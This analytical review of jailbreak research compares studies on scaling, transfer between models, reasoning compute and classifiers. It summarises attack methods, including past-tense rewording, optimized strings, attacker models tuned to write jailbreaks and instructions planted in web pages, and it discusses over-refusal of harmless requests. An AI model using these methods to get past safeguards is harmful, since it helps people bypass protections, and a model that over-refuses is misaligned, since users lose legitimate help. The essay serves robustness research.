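Attack strings optimized by an algorithm are the closest equivalent to image attacks, and Pfau classes them separately from attacks that exploit gaps in training. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that their geometric theory could extend to these strings, because a language model probably responds to vast numbers of meaningless token sequences as if they meant something. They have not tested this. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, a model trained to resist such strings was still vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense.

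### What carries over to refusal

The work on fragile but useful patterns fits the evidence on refusal best. The guard model WildGuard apparently learned to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety because they matched the labels in its training data. It had learned successfully from that data, but an attacker could exploit the pattern by adding one sentence. Refusal may depend on the grammar of commands in a similar way. If so, "generalization failure" needs qualifying, because the model may generalize well to new requests of the kind it trained on while using a feature that an attacker can easily change.

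Schmidt and colleagues use "generalization" in a stricter sense. Their network failed on new photos of the same kind as its training photos, under the same attack, whereas mismatched generalization concerns forms of request that refusal training probably left out. More examples of the same kind should help with the first problem but may not help with the second. The two problems probably overlap, though, because Wang and colleagues' larger dataset of plain refusals improved resistance to some unfamiliar attacks.

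The theory does help explain why repairing one jailbreak can take little data even though general robustness takes much more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed a few hundred examples to stop the past-tense attack, which changes requests in one known way. The attacker in the two-cloud model can choose the worst combination of changes to all d numbers. A developer whose attackers can combine languages, codes and stories faces a problem closer to that one, although the number of combinations is not a dimension in the mathematical sense.

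Over-refusal in language models corresponds to the accuracy that image classifiers lose on ordinary images when trained to resist adversarial ones. Training against the past-tense attack sharply increased over-refusal, but HARC reduced both over-refusal and the success of most attacks. Similarly, better training has improved image classifiers' accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial images. A trade-off in one experiment may therefore be due more to a crude training method than to an unavoidable conflict between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

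### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one image network often fools others. In Schmidt and colleagues' proof, a single change per class defeats any classifier trained on too little data, so the attacker does not need to know which classifier is in use. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to fragile patterns in the data that different networks all learn. If jailbreaks work in a similar way, they should transfer best between models that process text similarly.

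Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They scored each response for harmful help. A jailbreak's strength was the average of the ten scores, and its success depended on the highest.

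The researchers measured similarity using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal representations were closest to it in one model, then counted how many of those were also among the closest 100 in another model. Using harmless prompts kept the measure largely separate from refusal. Across the 380 pairs of models, the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

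The researchers then deliberately made models more similar by training a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them, but never on the teacher's responses to such requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student, including attack strings optimized on it, became more successful against the teacher.

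Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize out of distribution. Their experiment supports the idea that shared representations help jailbreaks transfer, but it doesn't show that those representations are flawed. Suppose that two models represent an encoded request similarly, and far from the plain requests in their refusal training. Both would then fail to refuse it, and the jailbreak would transfer because they had the same gap in generalization, even if nothing was wrong with their representations.

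The experiment also doesn't show whether the shared representations include the request's harm. Two models might both represent a disguised request as harmless, which would be a capability failure in both, or both might represent its harm and still fail to refuse. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by finding pairs of models between which a jailbreak transfers and comparing their harm judgments as well as their responses.

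### Three meanings of capability

In the debate about jailbreaks, a capability failure is a lack of understanding. The vision theories concern other kinds of capability. Bubeck and Sellke's law is about capacity, meaning whether a network has enough parameters to represent a smooth solution. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn study computation, meaning whether training can find a solution that the network could represent.

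A model can lack one of these and have the others. For instance, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the capacity to refuse requests disguised as code, since further training taught it to refuse most of them. Its original training had not produced that behavior, either because it lacked suitable examples or because the training method did not find it.

A model can also have too little computation while it is answering, a limit that the theorems about learning do not address. This may be why gpt-oss-20b missed more harmful goals at low reasoning effort than at high effort, even though its parameters and training were the same.

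Too little capacity, or too little computation during training, could cause a generalization failure. A model might recognize the harm in every disguised request when asked, yet be too small to learn a refusal rule that covers them all, or its training might produce an easier rule that works only for plain requests. Evidence that larger models resist attacks better would therefore not confirm the capability account. The abstract of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that larger models learn more from each example in adversarial training, which they could do without understanding harm any better.

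## Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

Newer and larger language models often resist jailbreaks better than older and smaller ones. The capability account predicts this, since a more capable model should be better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. But developers also give newer models more safety training and add filters, and either could produce the same improvement. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers have trained models of different sizes in the same way and compared models that differ more in safety training than in ability.

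### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a research family that comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same text, so its models differ in little except size. Those tested had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The more modern Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion.

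The researchers fine-tuned the models to sort inputs into two classes. The six tasks were detecting spam, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. The researchers then attacked the models by adding a short string of mostly meaningless tokens to each input, chosen either at random or by searching for tokens that would change the answer.

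They counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model that could not do the task would not look vulnerable. This is similar to testing jailbreaks only on requests the model recognizes as harmful. This filter works less well for the two conversation tasks, where no model was right much more than 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so some of the correct answers were probably luck.

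Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

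Howe and colleagues also ran a seventh test, in which the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. Each larger model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. They attribute this to the safety training that the chat models had already received, which larger models may have learned from more efficiently. Even without an attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests, while the largest refused 98%. The smallest model may have learned less from its refusal training, or it may have been worse at recognizing harm. The experiment did not measure recognition, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

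### What size adds to adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

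Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, so smaller models reached that level with less computation overall. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

The attack string always came at the end of the input during training, so the researchers also tested the models with the string in other positions. When they moved it to 90% of the way through the input, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, models of every size remained vulnerable. That last test took a lot of computation, and they ran it only once for each model.

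Moving the string to the beginning does not change what the rest of the input means, and the models could already classify the input correctly without the string. Their failure is therefore one of generalization. Larger models generalized further from the same training, but only to attacks close to those they had seen. If refusal training also generalizes further in larger models, they could become harder to jailbreak without getting better at recognizing harm.

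Small models sometimes generalized better than large ones. Training on random strings gave small models some protection against the stronger attack, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simple rules to spot an attack, so seeing many odd endings is enough to help them.

### Why attackers gain when both sides spend more

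An attacker can usually improve the odds by spending more computation. On the curve that Howe and colleagues use, the odds of success are

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation the attacker spends, and a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. If a is 1, for example, spending ten times as much raises a 1% success rate to about 9%. The researchers found this kind of smooth improvement against both ordinary and adversarially trained models, with no level of spending beyond which extra effort stopped helping.

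They then compared the attacker's costs with the developer's. For each size of model, they calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs as the developer spends more on adversarial training. If D is the computation spent on training and A is the computation an attacker then needs, the relationship is roughly

A = c × D^s

On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope s. If the slope were 1, doubling the training would double the effort an attacker needs. The slopes they measured were all below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. Quadrupling the training then only doubles the effort an attacker needs. If the attacker also quadruples their effort, they are using twice what is required, and the success rate rises above 2%.

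The slope describes how the compute each side needs grows, not which side uses more in total. A developer runs adversarial training once, while an attacker has to spend compute on each input. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was even less favorable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it usually does outside a laboratory.

Larger models helped the developer in a different way, by raising c. With the same amount of computation spent on training, they took more computation to attack, partly because each query to a larger model takes more computation. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. The researchers offer this as a possibility, and it depends on extending results from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters to far larger chat models.

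### The gap between attacker and target

Most people who jailbreak a chatbot use ordinary language rather than strings of meaningless tokens, and their success depends partly on their skill. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the role of attacker skill by having language models attack one another. They call the difference in general ability between the attacking model and its target the capability gap.

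The researchers measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. They fine-tuned 22 open models so they would agree to write jailbreaks, and paired these attackers with 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four known methods, including persuasion, role-play and gradual escalation over several messages. Each had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded the best method for each of more than 600 pairs.

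Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. Attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than their scores in science and engineering, perhaps because a good attacker needs to be persuasive. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and much faster beyond it.

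Four early Llama models, Llama 2 in all three sizes and Llama 3 8B, were far more resistant than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests too, and that Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

To turn the pattern into a forecast, the researchers used the logit, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 20% to 30% on the test adds 0.54 to the logit, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. This fits the intuition that the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the forecast is

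logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The researchers represent a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which has a logit of 2.18. A target that scores 62% has a logit of 0.49, so the gap is 1.69. For that gap, the right-hand side of the equation is 2.13, which corresponds to a success rate of 89%. By the same calculation, the human would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable target and 11% of the time against one that scores 95%.

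These figures may be too low, because the constant −0.79 conflicts with the fits for individual models. The appendix lists fits for 23 targets, not counting the four outliers. The constant is positive in 19 of them, and the median is 1.23, which gives a success rate of about 77% against an equally capable target. The numbers would agree much better if −0.79 were the gap at which half of the attacks succeed, so that logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79).

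| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Success if −0.79 is the constant | Success if −0.79 is the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% | 99% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% | 51% |

The last column also fits better with the researchers' statement that an attacker is highly effective when it is at least as capable as its target. On both readings, the success rate falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. But on the second reading, a person would still succeed half the time against a model that clearly outscored them on the test.

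### How much of the gap is the target's ability?

Each fit varies the attacker against a single target whose safety training stays the same, so the fits are good evidence that stronger attackers succeed more often. Forecasting results for future targets also requires assuming that making the target more capable has the same effect as making the attacker weaker.

The assumption holds only loosely. If the gap were all that mattered, every target would be equally vulnerable to an attacker of its own ability. According to the fits, such an attacker succeeds about 2% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 95% of the time against Qwen2.5 32B, a far more capable model. Safety training is more likely than understanding to explain the difference.

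Models from one family are easier to compare, since a developer probably trains all the sizes similarly. The fits for Qwen2.5 imply that an attacker scoring 31% on MMLU-Pro would succeed about 90% of the time against the smallest model, 82% against the 7-billion-parameter model and 52% against the largest. This is some of the better evidence that a target's own capability matters, but it doesn't show why. The larger models may recognize more harmful requests, or they may have learned more from the same refusal training.

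The advantage shrinks or disappears when the attacker improves too. Against an attacker of equal ability, the fits give an attack success rate of 79% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% for the largest. Some of this difference arises because very weak attackers often could not write a prompt in the required format, and Panfilov and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. But the difference means the gap in ability between attacker and target does not determine success alone, and larger models may be no safer if attackers can use equally large ones.

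The results for closed models are harder to interpret. All of them scored higher than every attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how a closed model fares against a stronger attacker. Their developers had probably invested more in safety than most open-model developers, and several of the closed models reason before answering, which may by itself make them harder to jailbreak. The four attack methods also don't cover everything a person might try. People remember what worked on one request and use it on the next, so a forecast based on these methods may underestimate human attackers.

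### Capability and robustness in a public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed under repeated attacks.

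The organizers compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how often successful attacks carried over to it. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but with many exceptions. The OpenAI models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not proportionately more robust.

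The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped run the competition. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, uses data from a competition with the same partner, probably this one, in which capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found that capability explained 83% of the variation across targets, but they left out the four outliers. They also included many small models, so their targets covered a wider range of ability. A relationship that is clear across a wide range can be hard to see among models that are all near the top.

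The competition's results are stronger evidence about the security of agents than about refusal training. In many attacks, the harmful instruction was hidden in material the agent had to read, such as a web page or an email. These indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. An agent that follows a hidden instruction may have mistaken the attacker's words for the user's, and the forbidden action may be harmless in other settings.

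In some agent systems, more capable models have been more vulnerable. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built teams of agents in which one member tried to manipulate the others into a harmful action. The attack success rate rose from 68% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 82% with a 70-billion-parameter one, and from 62% with GPT-4o-mini to 76% with GPT-4.1.

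The manipulating agent used the same model as its targets, so more capable targets also faced a more capable attacker. That cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks that used a fixed sentence in the user's message also succeeded more often on the larger Llama model (64%, compared with 52% on the smaller one). A more capable agent may simply be better at carrying out an instruction it has accepted. Nöther and colleagues found an exception in the reasoning model Qwen3, on which attacks succeeded 40% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight models.

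### When a robustness test measures general ability

Whether more capable models seem harder to jailbreak depends on what a test counts as robustness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. To see which safety tests allow this, the researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 general benchmarks. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A positive correlation means that more capable models did better on the safety test.

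| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Language questions chosen because they fooled older models (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Language questions with typos and changed words (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 |
| A version with stronger alterations (AdvGLUE++) | 0.46 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −0.43 |
| Strings optimized by an algorithm | −0.28 |

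The researchers suggest that static tests, which use a fixed set of difficult inputs, are more likely to track general ability than tests that adapt their attacks to the model. This fits their results for images, where accuracy on a fixed set of difficult photos correlated at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while robustness to attacks calculated for each network correlated at −0.42.

The distinction works less well for language, because the jailbreaks in these tests were also ready-made, developed by attackers on other models. The tests also define success differently, which probably matters more. Greater ability directly helps a model pass ANLI, because it has to understand a difficult sentence. To pass a jailbreak test, a model has to avoid giving harmful help, which greater ability also makes it better at giving.

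In Ren and colleagues' study, the more capable chat models of 2024 were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Each test was scored so that a higher number meant more failed attacks, so the negative correlations mean that attacks succeeded more often on more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as agreeing with their finding that capable targets are harder to jailbreak.

The two studies may disagree partly because they treated Llama 2 differently. In the earlier study, Llama 2 was among the less capable models and was very resistant to jailbreaks, while the Mistral models were more capable and had less safety training. With only 26 models, a few like these could produce a negative correlation. Panfilov and colleagues excluded Llama 2 from their trend, so the direction of the correlation may depend on whether a study includes a few heavily safety-trained models.

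### How the leading models have changed

Some leading models have become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. One of its measures is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, this time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

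Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, while the later one needed new work, so the 40-fold increase partly reflects whether a ready-made attack was available. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method that produces them against the best-defended systems.

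Tests of Anthropic's models in 2026 had similar results. The security company 0DIN keeps a catalog of known jailbreaks and tries them on new models. Its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing.

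A catalog of known attacks is a static test, so developers can train or filter against it. The fall from 130 to 11 shows that old jailbreaks stop working, but a determined attacker would look for new ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four types of automated attack to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful goals. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it had worked. All three models resisted most of the attacks, but sustained automated attempts still jailbroke each of them.

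Not every kind of resistance has improved with each release. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online commentary on Anthropic's published safety tests, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on an automated assessment of its behavior but slightly worse than Opus 5. Its relative weaknesses were cooperating with misuse and accepting claims of authorization that it could not check. Its resistance to instructions hidden in other material had improved.

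### Filters that do the refusing

Many of these results describe a whole system, not just a language model. Developers often add classifiers such as guard models, which can block a jailbreak prompt that the model itself would have answered. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic disputed the claim and emphasized its classifiers.

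If P(pass) is the probability that an attack and its answer get past the classifiers, the success rate for the system is

ASR = P(pass) × P(model answers, given that the attack passes)

In a hypothetical example, an older model's classifiers let through 50% of attacks and the model answers 10% of those, so 5% succeed. A newer model's classifiers let through only 10% of attacks and the model answers 20% of those, so 2% succeed. An outside tester would see a safer system, although the newer model is twice as likely to answer an attack that reaches it. This assumes that the classifiers are equally likely to miss any attack. In practice, an attack that fools the model may also be more likely to fool a classifier.

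Developers also deliberately filter more capable models more strictly. Anthropic widened the safety margin of its classifiers for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but it tested the model and classifiers together, so the result gives little indication of how the model would behave without them.

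A comparison within one system avoids part of this problem. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The model's general capability was the same in both cases. He attributes the 30-fold difference to the company's targeted work on a small set of dangerous requests, through classifiers or additional training, and says more generally that progress has been "driven by effort and investment".

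It seems unlikely that the model is much better at recognizing harm in biology than elsewhere, since recognizing a dangerous biology question often takes expert knowledge that isn't usually needed to recognize a request for abuse or fraud. Even so, the comparison cannot show how much of the protection came from the model's own refusals.

### Which account fits the scaling results?

GPT-4 was more vulnerable to Base64 than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fits the capability account's prediction that a disguise works better once a model can read it. The account also predicts that the disguise stops working as models become still more capable. The Qwen2.5 results fit that prediction, because a weak attacker did worse as the target grew. But the smallest Qwen2.5 models also refused fewer plainly worded requests, so failing to see through disguises was not their only weakness.

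Llama 2 is a difficult case for the capability account. If resisting disguised requests required great ability, a weak model like Llama 2 7B should have been among the easiest to jailbreak, yet it was one of the hardest. Since Llama 2 also refuses many harmless requests, it may have achieved some of this resistance by refusing anything suspicious without recognizing what was wrong with it. Llama 2 therefore shows that a model can resist jailbreaks without much capability, but not that it can do so while remaining useful.

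The generalization account better explains why size did not reliably help the classifiers that had no safety training, and why adversarial training left even the largest ones vulnerable to strings in a new position. It also fits the uneven protection Davies describes, which was strong only on subjects where a company had concentrated its efforts. The competing-objectives hypothesis would explain much of the same evidence, since it also predicts that refusal training helps and size alone does not.

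None of these studies measured recognition separately from refusal in models of different sizes. An experimenter could do so by giving every size in one family the same refusal training, with no outside classifiers, and asking each model in a separate exchange whether each disguised request is harmful. The experimenter could then compare how often a small and a large model refuse the requests that both recognize as harmful. If the large model still refused more of them, it would be generalizing refusal better, but if both refused equally often, the large model's overall advantage would come from recognizing more of the harm.

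## Does more reasoning before answering make models harder to jailbreak?

Comparing models of different sizes rarely isolates the effect of ability, because larger models have often had different or better refusal training. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a single model and varying only how much computation it spends on reasoning before it answers, known as inference-time compute. The model's weights and refusal training stay the same, so any change in its resistance to jailbreaks must come from how it processes the request.

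If an attack stops working when the model reasons for longer, the model's training must already have taught it enough to refuse. That rules out missing knowledge as the cause, but it doesn't fully settle whether the failure is one of generalization or capability, since either can explain the improvement.

### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They requested different amounts of reasoning, but did not train the models against the attacks or tell them anything about the attacks.

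Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. An attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the space between the markers with examples of the wrong behavior. In others, a second language model wrote an attack, received a description of how the target had responded, and tried again, up to 25 times. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

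As the model reasoned more, the multiply-by-seven attack succeeded more often at first, then less often. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning, the model could not carry out the attacker's instructions properly. The capability account predicts a similar rise and fall for disguised requests.

A stronger attack used soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words in the model's input. An algorithm can adjust these numbers directly, which ordinary users cannot do. More reasoning helped against soft tokens in nearly every task, although the attack still succeeded when it used enough of them.

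These tasks test whether a model keeps following an instruction under attack, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Two other experiments come closer to jailbreaks as defined here. In the first, the researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to each of 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored the models on the worst tenth of their responses. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In the second, forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

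The testers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. The prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This comparison is uneven, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all worked at a higher level first, while those tried at the highest had all worked at a lower one.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

Extra reasoning made little difference when the attacking language model could reword harmful requests freely. To succeed, an attack only had to obtain information relevant to the original request, and the attacking model managed this within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Its rewording often removed any sign of a malicious purpose and left a general question on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the answers did not violate the policies o1 had learned, even though the judge scored them as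 harmful.

They also attribute the results for past-tense requests to ambiguity. When examples of compliance were placed before a request, up to 25% of past-tense requests were answered, compared with less than 5% of the originals, and more reasoning did not clearly help. The judge counted as a failure one answer that described in general terms how people had plagiarized academic work. However, o1 had also answered past-tense requests after noting in its reasoning that they might be harmful, so ambiguity may not explain every failure.

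No amount of reasoning can recover a purpose that the wording does not reveal, so these cases don't help to choose between the accounts.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt had less effect on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, but a particularly confusing input could also cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer.

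### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it give its final answer. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

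More reasoning helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of these instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. It also got better at protecting a secret in its own instructions, succeeding about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. But the models' refusal rates on harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

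Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle what the model should do. The prompts in the first two tasks also stated the rule to follow, so a model could check its planned answer against it, whereas for harmful requests it had to rely on its training. The harmful requests were also mostly direct and undisguised. If the models already recognized the harm, the capability account correctly predicts no improvement. The generalization account does too, because refusal training usually covers requests like these.

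Everything so far concerns the final answer. OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, but many open models display it, and an attacker may find harmful material there even if the model then refuses. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the answer, robustness fell as the reasoning budget grew. On planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model's score dropped from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, scores fell by 20% to 40%.

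Their explanation is that each additional token gives harmful text another chance to appear, much as repeating an attack gives it another chance to succeed. If each token had a 0.01% chance of being harmful, for example, the chance of at least one harmful token would be about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Some decline in robustness is inevitable because a longer text contains everything in the shorter one and more. The danger in practice depends on the attack. Planted instructions usually matter only if they change the final answer, but a secret leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning.

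Hiding the reasoning does not remove every risk. Some models can use outside tools while they reason, and in a simulation of this, one model's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Participants in a competition also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini.

### The RICH hypothesis

Longer reasoning gave o1 only modest protection against altered images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photos changed slightly to fool chatbots, the attack success rate against a version of o1 with vision fell from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training, because the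 model can then combine familiar parts to understand an unfamiliar whole.

The researchers tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. An algorithm altered each image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, color or texture. To add computation, they told the model to trust a written description of the object over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed.

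| Adversarial training | Large changes allowed, no instruction | Large changes, description repeated five times | Small changes allowed, no instruction | Small changes, description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| A little | 6.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| A lot | 25.4 | 63.2 | Failed within 100 steps | Failed within 100 steps |

The model with the most adversarial training gained the most from the extra text. The model with only a little adversarial training gained more when the attacker could make only small changes, which kept the images closer to its training data. Both results fit the hypothesis, but reading a repeated description of the object is very different from reasoning about an image.

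McDonald and colleagues also asked the models to reason briefly before classifying the Attack-Bard images. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model without adversarial training, and by 9.5 and 11.0 points for the other two. With only 200 images, these differences are too small to be strong evidence. A better test used a single reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, with and without adversarial training of its image-processing part. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped substantially only with that training, but some of the trained versions gained little from longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit. This explanation makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

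Another experiment shows why longer reasoning can fail to help. The researchers had each of the three models describe the altered photos, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the photos from the descriptions alone. The model without adversarial training described one picture of a bird as an abstract image of a person swimming. Claude did no better with this model's descriptions when it reasoned for longer, because they lacked the information it needed.

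Applied to jailbreaks, the hypothesis combines the generalization and capability accounts. To refuse a harmful request written in a cipher, a model must be able to decode it and to recognize and refuse the plain version. If training has taught both abilities but never used them together, the model may answer the coded request, which is a generalization failure. Reasoning can then connect the two abilities, as when o1 decoded a ROT13 request and applied its rules to the result. If the model can't read the cipher, more reasoning won't fix that capability failure.

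McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on images rather than on refusals of written requests. The o1 results with soft tokens also do not fit the hypothesis neatly, because reasoning helped even though soft tokens can be quite unlike the representations of real words. As with mismatched generalization, the hypothesis makes clear predictions only if researchers measure closeness to the training data before they see whether an attack works.

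### Training models to reason about harm

If reasoning helps only when a model has suitable material to reason with, developers can try to supply that material. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trained them to apply those rules before answering. OpenAI said earlier models failed because they had no time to think through difficult requests before responding, and because they had to infer the rules from labeled examples instead of learning them directly. The first problem resembles a capability failure caused by too little computation, and the second could cause a generalization failure.

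OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gave the model safety-related requests with the relevant rules, and collected reasoning and answers that referred to those rules. A second model, also given the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the filtered examples, so that it learned to recall and use the rules when they weren't in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the rules.

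OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. Being quicker to refuse cannot explain both improvements. But the four models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning the safety rules, from reasoning or from greater general ability.

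*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) builds on the method by adding reasoning from earlier cases to reasoning from written rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to their base models, which would fit the competing-objectives hypothesis.

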